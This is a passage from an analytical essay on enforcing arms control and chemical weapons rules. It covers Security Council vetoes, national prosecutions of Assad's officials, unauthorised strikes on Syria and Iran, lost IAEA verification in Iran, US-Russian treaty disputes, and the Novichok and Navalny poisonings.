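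An ICJ judgment binds the parties, but if the losing state ignores it, the winner can turn only to the Security Council for enforcement. In 1986 the court held that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States then vetoed a Council resolution calling for compliance.

### The French case over the 2013 sarin attack

National courts can prosecute individuals without involving the UN. In 2021, France opened an investigation into the sarin attack on Ghouta after a French-Syrian woman and a Syrian human rights organisation filed a complaint. The woman's French nationality gave the prosecutors jurisdiction (Arab News, *French prosecutors charge former Assad general with war crimes*).

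In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals for complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. Assad was still president, and international law normally protects a sitting head of state from prosecution in another country's courts. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the warrant for Assad in June 2024, but France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, annulled it on 25 July 2025 (Lemos 2025, *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*).

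JURIST's *France court overturns arrest warrant against former Syria president Bashar Al-Assad* reports that the court rejected two arguments for an exception to immunity. One was that gassing civilians cannot be part of a head of state's functions. The other was that the ban on such crimes is a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and therefore overrides immunity. The court's position is cautious but has a practical justification, because without the immunity any country's judges could order the arrest of a visiting president, and governments would use that power against their enemies.

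On the same day, the court narrowed the protection for people who do not hold such an office by ruling that functional immunity, which covers the official acts of current and former officials, does not apply to international crimes. The case concerned a former governor of Syria's central bank. FIDH (2025), a human rights federation that had taken part in the case, called the decision a landmark. Assad had by then lost power and his personal immunity with it. AP's *France’s highest court upholds some of Bashar Assad’s legal protections* (2025) reports that the court said judges could now issue new warrants for him. French judges did so, but Assad lives in Moscow, and Russia has shown no intention of handing him over.

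France did gain custody of one of the generals. Lebanese authorities arrested Bassam al-Hassan in Beirut on 18 November 2026 and extradited him two weeks later, and French prosecutors charged him on 3 December. The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026) describes him as the liaison between Assad's office and Syria's chemical weapons research centre. He has not commented publicly on the charges. In October, the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR had reported that he could stay in Lebanon under an arrangement involving American authorities, who hoped for information about a missing American journalist. If that is correct, a Western government delayed the case because it wanted that information.

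Syrian courts have moved faster, but so far on other crimes. In August 2026 a court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in his absence. *Syrian court sentences Assad, his brother to death in absentia* (Altawell, 2026) lists offences that include murder and torture but not the use of chemical weapons. The death sentence may make it harder for Syria to obtain suspects from European countries, which do not extradite people to face execution.

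More than thirteen years passed between the sarin attack and the charges against Hassan. An officer who expects his government to survive would give the risk of prosecution little weight. A ruler has even less to fear from foreign courts, since he is immune from prosecution there while in office. The ICC does not recognise this immunity, and it has issued warrants for sitting presidents, including Vladimir Putin in 2023. The veto of 2014 therefore protected Assad from the court best placed to charge him while he was in power.

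### Proposals to restrain the veto

Amending the UN Charter to abolish or limit the veto would require the consent of all five permanent members. Most reformers have therefore asked them to restrain their own use of the veto.

France proposed in 2013 that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. At the request of at least 50 states, the Secretary-General would decide whether a situation qualified. Mexico joined the initiative, and more than 100 governments support it, but France is the only permanent member among them. The original version made an exception where a permanent member's vital interests were at stake. Russia could have claimed that exception for Syria, where it had a naval base and, from 2015, its own forces.

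A group of smaller states led by Liechtenstein presented a code of conduct in 2015. Governments that sign it promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 have signed, including France and Britain. Neither has cast a veto since 1989, so the promise has been easy for them to keep. The United States, Russia and China, which have cast all the vetoes since 1989, have not signed.

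Jennifer Trahan, a law professor at New York University, argues that some vetoes are already unlawful. The Council gets its powers from the Charter and must respect the Charter's purposes, so in her view a member may not use its veto to help atrocities continue. She adds that a veto can breach other duties, such as the duty to prevent genocide. She proposes that the Assembly ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, a request that no permanent member can block.

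Her argument is stronger on a state's responsibility for a veto than on the veto's legal effect. A country may well break the Genocide Convention by blocking efforts to stop a genocide. But the Charter's only express limit on a permanent member's vote is the duty to abstain in certain disputes, and it does not say who could declare a veto void. If the Council's president counted a vetoed resolution as adopted, Russia or the United States would refuse to recognise it, and the Council would face the same kind of dispute as it did over the Iran sanctions. An advisory opinion would not bind anyone, though it might make a veto more embarrassing.

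All three proposals concern atrocities, so they apply more readily to the use of weapons than to their development. A sarin attack on a town is a war crime with identifiable victims. A hidden stockpile or enrichment plant violates a treaty, and some countries' laws punish the people involved, but the ICC's statute does not make possessing such weapons a crime. The code of conduct could have covered the sanctions on Syria that Russia and China vetoed in 2017, and arguably the renewal of the joint investigation, but it would not have covered the expert panels on North Korea and Iran.

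A similar pledge for arms control would need a different trigger, such as a non-compliance finding by the IAEA's Board or the OPCW's Executive Council. The permanent members could not veto the finding, but they would have to promise in advance to respect it even against an ally. Western governments might hesitate as much as Russia and China, given how lightly the IAEA's Board treated South Korea in 2004.

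## Military force without Council authorisation

A veto can prevent the Security Council from authorising an attack on a violator, but it cannot stop a government willing to attack without authorisation. Since 1981, Israel and Western states have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and chemical weapons sites in Syria, without the Council's permission. The strikes usually hit their targets, but some left inspectors knowing less than before.

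### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state. The Charter makes two relevant exceptions. The Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

Breaking an arms control treaty is not an armed attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA Statute refer serious cases to UN bodies, and neither allows members to enforce compliance by force. The law of countermeasures excludes force, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared by consensus that states must not carry out armed reprisals. Fry argues that the Council's practice has extended collective security from breaches of the peace to the mere possession of certain weapons. But that discretion belongs to the Council, and individual states do not acquire it when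 the Council is deadlocked.

Governments that attack without Council authorisation usually rely on one of two disputed doctrines. The first is anticipatory self-defence. Its classic test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming", with no other choice and no time to deliberate. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a preventive attack on a weapon that a rival might finish in a few years. In 2004 a panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan made the same distinction, and said that a state with evidence of a more distant threat should take that evidence to the Council.

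Supporters of preventive attacks reply that the Council may do nothing, and that the last chance to destroy a nuclear plant may pass long before a bomb is ready. But a government that reasons this way decides for itself whether its forecast is sound. Iran could use the same argument to justify attacking Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT.

The other doctrine is humanitarian intervention. Britain is one of the few states that openly claim it as a legal right. Britain holds that a state may use force without the Council if there is convincing evidence of extreme suffering on a large scale, there is no practicable alternative, and the force is necessary and proportionate to relieving the suffering. The main precedent is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. The Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected the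 doctrine a year later. When world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities in 2005, they left decisions on force to the Council.

### Syria gives up its declared weapons

After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, President Barack Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syrian government targets and would ask Congress to approve. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons, though he doubted that Assad would. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day, and Syria welcomed it. By 14 September Kerry and Lavrov had agreed on a timetable and Syria had submitted its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

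Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. The last of them left the country by sea in June 2014, and an American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. Air strikes could hardly have removed so much, and bombing the stores might have released the chemicals over nearby towns.

The American threat of force probably influenced Syria's decision to give up its chemical weapons, since Syria had stayed out of the Convention for two decades and changed its position within days. Assad denied this, telling Russian television that he had agreed because of Russia. The threat was weaker than it looked, because the British parliament had voted against taking part and Congress seemed likely to refuse as well. But Russia could not veto an American attack, so it had a reason to persuade its ally to give up the weapons,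 and it could offer a deal that left Assad in power. The threat was also legally doubtful, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use.

On 27 September the Council unanimously endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118. The United States, Britain and France had wanted a stronger guarantee of penalties, but Russia would not accept automatic ones. As a compromise, the Council promised to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply or if anyone used chemical weapons there. Choosing the measures required another vote, so Russia and China were able to veto the sanctions proposed in 2017.

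Much of the pressure on Syria ended once the threat of an American attack had passed. Reports of chlorine attacks began to increase in April 2014, while some of the declared chemicals were still in the country. Syria had also kept back the bombs and rockets whose existence inspectors confirmed in 2026. The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine. The deal removed most of a far deadlier arsenal, but the government kept using gas.

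### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

The United States did attack Syria in April 2017, and it did so again a year later with Britain and France.

| | 7 April 2017 | 14 April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun | Chlorine attack on Douma |
| Attackers | United States | United States, Britain and France |
| Targets | Shayrat airbase | Barzah research centre in Damascus; a storage site and a bunker near Homs |
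| Missiles | 59 | 105, of which 76 hit Barzah |
| Main justification | Deterring the spread and use of chemical weapons | Britain: humanitarian intervention; France: Syria's breaches of the Convention and Resolution 2118; United States: deterrence |
| Later chemical attacks | Chlorine at Saraqib and Douma within a year; no confirmed sarin attack | One further chlorine attack alleged by the United States, in May 2019 |

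Only Britain set out a detailed argument under international law. Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor whom a leading opposition politician had consulted, concluded that the strikes were unlawful because neither the Charter nor customary law contains the right Britain claimed. The strikes also fitted Britain's own conditions poorly, because they could do little for Syrian civilians when conventional weapons were causing most of the deaths. On the day of the 2018 strikes, Russia proposed that the Council condemn them as aggression, but only China and Bolivia joined Russia in voting for the draft. Eight members voted against it and four abstained, which suggests that many governments tolerated the attack without endorsing a right to carry it out.

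The choice of targets raised doubts too. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 and reported no activity there that violated the Convention. The allies struck a week after the Douma attack, before inspectors had reached the town. An American general said the strikes had set the Syrian programme back for years but acknowledged that some of it remained.

The 2017 American strike on Syria did not stop the use of chlorine. It may have discouraged the use of sarin, but there is no way to tell whether the government feared more missiles or had decided that it no longer needed sarin. The same doubt applies to the lull in chemical attacks after the 2018 strike. Both strikes were deliberately small. The Americans warned Russia before the first, and the planners of the second chose targets that would avoid Russian casualties. A patron with troops in the country can therefore limit an attack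 even if it cannot veto it.

### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and Iraq had not yet started up. Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA had reported no breach of its safeguards. In Resolution 487, the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

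Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to challenge this argument in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm plan to do so. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium from the reactor unnoticed. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave far more money and staff to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 war.

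Her evidence suggests that the bombing probably strengthened Iraq's determination to get nuclear weapons. It cannot show what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, and Saddam was interested in nuclear weapons before the attack. Still, the programme continued after the bombing until a lost war and intrusive inspections ended it ten years later.

Israel had more success in Syria. On 6 September 2007 it bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. The programme apparently depended on this one site and a foreign supplier, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Assad not to retaliate. The Council never condemned the attack. In 2014 Islamic State captured much of the surrounding province, which many Israelis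 regard as the best argument for the bombing.

The attack still weakened the IAEA's case. The agency did not learn what Israeli and American intelligence knew until April 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general at the time, complained that Israel had bombed the site before raising questions about it. If inspectors had asked to see the site in 2007, Syria would have had to let them in or openly refuse. But it might also have hidden the equipment, and Israel was unwilling to take that risk.

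### The attacks on Iran

Iran's programme was much larger, and inspectors were monitoring the main sites. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired hundreds of missiles at it in 2024, and that the nuclear threat was imminent. The United States told the Council it had acted in collective self-defence. But the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the attacks illegal, a view that many international lawyers share.

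On the day the Israeli attack began, Grossi reminded the IAEA Board of earlier resolutions in which member states had declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter. Israel could reply that Iran's facilities were not peaceful, but it was the inspectors' job to determine whether they were.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a longer war. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy water plant. They also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides had not agreed on a settlement by mid-November. The American veto rules out a Council condemnation like the one Israel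 received in 1981.

### What inspectors can no longer verify

Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors were inside Fordow on 10 June and in the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June Iran told them of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and they arranged to examine it the next day, but the bombing began before they could. They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

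The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites under an agreement that Grossi and Iran signed in Cairo in September, but Iran never let them into the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board demanded a full account of its uranium.

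The IAEA's latest estimate is that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one nuclear bomb, so the stockpile could supply about ten if enriched further (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6). Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Grossi gave the same figure but added that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon.

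In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency still could not say where this uranium was or what condition it was in. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Inspectors had recently visited only Bushehr. The report contains no evidence that Iran has moved material into a weapons programme. However, the agency said it could not rule this out and called the gap a matter of "serious proliferation concern", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

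The bombing caused only part of the loss. Iran had ended the inspectors' wider access in February 2021 and removed their surveillance equipment in June 2022. By the time of the attacks, the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had made, and it does not expect to recover that knowledge. Nobody outside Iran can therefore be sure how many centrifuges survive elsewhere.

Each side blames the other for the present deadlock. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iranian officials also fear that the United States could use inspection data to choose its next targets, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. The American offer of $20 million for information about the nuclear programme has not helped. Grossi answers that Iran may not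 suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, agrees.

The agency has the better legal argument, since the agreement has no clause that excuses a state under attack. Iran's practical concern is still reasonable for the enriched uranium, because an attacker would want to know where it is. The concern is much less convincing for the Tehran Research Reactor, whose location is already well known. The agency found no sign that the attacks of June 2025 had affected the reactor, yet Iran has kept inspectors out of it this year.

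The timing of the attacks may also affect future votes on the Board. Israel attacked one day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran then turned against the agency as well as its attackers. There is no evidence that the Board meant to prepare the way for an attack, but governments that oppose one now have a reason to hesitate before declaring a state in breach. Inspected states also have a reason to treat inspectors as if they were gathering information for an attack.

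### Was the delay worth the cost?

Defenders of the attacks on Iran point first to the physical damage. Before June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three main enrichment plants. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 machines in all and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Years of sanctions had not stopped Iran from installing the centrifuges. A country that has to rebuild its factories is also easier to catch, and its government may change before it finishes, as Syria's did.

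But Iran does not need most of those centrifuges to make a bomb. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work required for a weapon, so a small hidden plant could finish the job if the stockpile survived. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the Institute for Science and International Security, which counted the destroyed centrifuges, named a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild. The 2026 war did not settle the matter either, as the IAEA's overall assessment had barely changed after three months of war, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli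 strikes*.

Critics add that bombing inspected sites encourages governments to hide what they build. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says that Iran put facilities underground because the United States and Israel had threatened to attack them. His explanation is convenient, since Iran also built some of its sites in secret and declared them only when it expected to be found out. But the incentive he describes is real, because declaring a site gives its coordinates to an agency whose members include possible attackers.

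The attacks have also strengthened Iranian calls to leave the NPT, which would end the duty to admit inspectors. Members of parliament debated leaving in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año* reported that Grossi said leaving was Iran's sovereign decision but would not be wise. Iran had threatened to leave before the attacks, so they are not the only cause. If Iran leaves, the attackers will have lost both inspections and the legal basis for them.

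On the evidence so far, the attacks caused delays at the plants they destroyed, but nobody can say how long Iran would need at a plant that inspectors have not seen. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, called the strikes of June 2025 a major blow to both the nuclear programme and verification. While it lasted, the 2015 nuclear deal did more to limit the programme and to verify it, because it shrank the stockpile and let inspectors measure what remained. However, some of its limits would have expired, and it did not survive the American withdrawal.

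The United States and Iran tried to return to a bargain of this kind. In June 2026 their presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later Trump declared it over, according to the Persian text of the agency's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. In 2013 Assad could expect that giving up his declared weapons would spare him an attack, and it did. Iran has less reason to expect the same, because the attacks of February 2026 began two days after a round of talks in Geneva.

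## When the violator is itself a permanent member

All five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons, so no government is likely to bomb one of them to enforce a treaty. Each can also veto any penalty the Council considers. The United States and the Soviet Union understood this when they began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces in 1969, and they gave the Council no part in enforcing their agreements. Each side relied on its freedom to stop complying if the other cheated.

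### Reciprocity in place of the Council

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows one party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach. A material breach means rejecting the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose, so a late report does not qualify.

Most nuclear treaties also contain a withdrawal clause like the one North Korea used to leave the NPT, so a party can leave without proving a breach. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty so that it could build missile defences. Russia renounced a separate treaty on nuclear warheads the next day.

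The ABM Treaty, signed in 1972, also helped each side judge the other's conduct. It set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could raise suspicions in private, and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Neither government had to convince an inspectorate or a third country before it acted.

Reciprocity makes a response to cheating likely, because the injured state doesn't need anyone's permission. But it usually only restores the balance that would have existed without the treaty, and Iklé thought this response was too weak to deter anyone. Reciprocity hurts a violator only if the violator values the treaty more than the gains from cheating.

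### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would do little to guide a nationwide missile defence. In the summer of 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, facing across Soviet territory.

The Americans raised the radar in the Commission within months. The Soviet delegation replied that it would track satellites, and that nobody could judge its legality until it was working. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) explain that this was not credible because the radar faced the horizon instead of the sky and was far larger than satellite tracking required. American agencies agreed that it broke the treaty, though they disagreed about its purpose.

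Former Soviet officials later said they had first chosen a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They knew Krasnoyarsk was illegal and expected the United States to find the radar, but thought Washington would treat the breach as a technicality. If so, near-certain detection failed to deter them because they expected a weak response.

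The Soviet Union complained in turn that the United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with modern ones, although neither place is on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that the treaty permitted it to modernise existing radars. The Soviet objection had some merit, because the new radars were of a different and more capable type. From 1985 Soviet negotiators offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at both sites, but the United States refused.

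In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev instead proposed removing the radar's equipment in return for a promise that neither side would leave the ABM Treaty, and later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation", and blamed the military for misleading the political leadership. Koch and her co-authors find that hard to believe, since in 1987 Shevardnadze had signed guidance on how to defend the radar.

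American pressure was less consistent than this result suggests. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later he signed a treaty with Gorbachev banning intermediate-range missiles. In August 1988 the United States said that the radar made a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (START) impossible. By 1990, after the Soviet admission, it required only reasonable progress on dismantling the radar, and Gorbachev signed START with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, in 1991. Reagan also rejected a proposal to declare a material breach.

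The link to START worked because Gorbachev wanted the agreement, better relations with the West and lower military spending. Giving up a half-built radar was also a fairly small sacrifice, and the United States could watch the demolition by satellite. Koch and colleagues doubt that an earlier Soviet government would have yielded.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. Inspectors monitored compliance until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

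With no inspections, the American case rested on secret intelligence. Thomas Moore, a former Republican Senate aide, wrote in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that a government that cannot share its evidence can do little more than assert a violation. Russia denied the charge for years. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, but they could not verify the range by looking at the canister.

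Russia made three accusations in return, about American target missiles, armed drones and the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania. The accusation about the launchers was the most serious, because American warships use the same type to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the version in Romania could not fire them. But sixteen days after the treaty ended, it test-fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of that type. The test showed that Russia's concern was reasonable, though it did not prove that the launchers in Romania had violated the treaty. Visits to the base and to Russian missile units might have resolved both this complaint and the American one about Russian missiles.

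Moore argued that Russia could have taken its complaints to the treaty's Special Verification Commission if they were serious. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended the treaty, which ended on 2 August.

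Ending the treaty was a weak threat because Russian leaders had complained since 2007 that China and other neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. American officials had a similar reason to leave, since China had hundreds of such missiles and was not bound by the treaty. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is accurate, the Americans were right about the missile's range.

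### New START

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

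President Vladimir Putin suspended the New START treaty in February 2023 but said Russia would keep to its numerical limits. He mainly cited the war in Ukraine, accusing the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The treaty contained no right to suspend it over a war elsewhere, so Russia needed a US breach to justify the suspension, and it could point to a possible one in an older dispute. The United States had converted about 100 submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they no longer counted towards the limits, and Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. This was a legitimate technical complaint, but Russia had argued over it for years without stopping inspections.

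The United States responded to Russia's violations in kind, as the law of countermeasures allows. It stopped sharing data on its missiles, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld technical information on test launches. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, doubts that Russia cared about these measures. She wanted penalties that would weaken Russia's war effort in Ukraine.

In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Dodge asks how the department could know the number was small without inspections. Her doubt is fair, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile. Still, the United States could have loaded many extra warheads onto its own missiles, which gave Russia a reason not to go far above the limit.

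In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called for a new and better one instead. Its expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits.

### What differed between the three cases

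| | Krasnoyarsk radar | INF missile | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach | Radar in a forbidden place | Missile with a forbidden range | Refusing inspections and data |
| American evidence | Satellite images | Mostly secret intelligence | Russia's own announcement |
| Moscow's complaint about the United States | Thule and Fylingdales radars | Launchers in Romania, target missiles, drones | Converted launch tubes and bombers |
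| Main American response | Refusing to conclude START | Withdrawal | Withholding data and visas |
| Result | Radar dismantled | Treaty ended in 2019 | Treaty expired in 2026 |

The violator's interest in further agreements explains the results better than the strength of the evidence does, since Russia's refusal of New START inspections was the least disputed of the three breaches. Gorbachev wanted START. By 2014, Russia apparently wanted the new missile more than the INF Treaty, and by 2023 it was using New START to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine.

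Koch and colleagues add that a treaty between two states is easier to enforce than one with many members. American allies were never much alarmed by the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the authors doubt that they would have insisted on its removal for six years. But both later treaties failed although only Washington and Moscow made the decisions. (Several other former Soviet states were formally parties to the INF Treaty but had little say in its fate.)

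### Why suspension does not work for chemical weapons

The same remedy makes little sense for a ban on chemical weapons. Under Article 60, the members of a multilateral treaty can agree unanimously to suspend it towards a violator, and a state specially affected by the breach can do so on its own. But a state that suspended the Chemical Weapons Convention towards Russia would be claiming a right to use nerve agents against Russians. No Western government wants that right, and the Convention bans such use "under any circumstances", so governments have had to look for other penalties.

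Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within twelve hours. No member has requested a challenge inspection. A search of a Russian laboratory months after a poisoning might find nothing, which would help to clear Russia.

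### Salisbury and Navalny

In March 2018 a nerve agent from the Soviet-developed Novichok family nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after coming into contact with the same poison in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

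At Britain's request, OPCW experts took their own samples, and OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison. The experts' task did not include tracing the poison's origin. The Security Council debated the attack but adopted nothing.

Russia's one fair complaint about procedure was that Britain gave it little more than a day to explain itself, although the Convention allows ten days to answer a formal request for clarification. Russia also proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council rejected by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Few governments would let a suspected state help run the investigation. In 2021, 45 countries used the ten-day procedure over a later poisoning, and Russia answered with questions of its own.

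More than two dozen countries expelled about 150 Russian officials over Salisbury, and Russia expelled a similar number in return. The United States and the EU added sanctions. In November 2019 the OPCW's members agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, the first time they had extended the list. Russia joined the consensus after the members also accepted chemicals it had proposed. The listing obliges states to declare any stocks of these agents, but using an unlisted poison as a weapon was already illegal.

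In August 2020, ten weeks after the new list took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to a nerve agent that was similar to those on the list but not listed itself. The penalties for Salisbury had not deterred whoever poisoned him. The EU sanctioned six Russians and a state research institute.

Navalny survived, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. Epibatidine is a toxin from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia, according to the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026). The five governments reported Russia to the OPCW (Michigan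 Public, 2026).

The five governments have strong evidence of the poison but weaker evidence of who gave it to Navalny. The samples were smuggled out of Russia, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), so outsiders cannot check who handled them on the way. The governments inferred Russian responsibility from means, motive and opportunity. That is reasonable when the victim was a prisoner in state custody, and Russia could have allowed an independent examination of the body but did not. The Nation's *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026) reported that Russian officials dismissed the finding as Western propaganda.

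The case also exposed a gap in the OPCW's ability to test for toxins. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain backed a new network of laboratories for this work, saying it would help identify a toxin and its user. In autumn 2026, when Russia had no seat on the Executive Council, the council approved by consensus the plan to strengthen toxin analysis.

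### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

Police may use tear gas against rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping it into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them. In May 2024 the OPCW said that neither side had sufficiently substantiated its accusations against the other.

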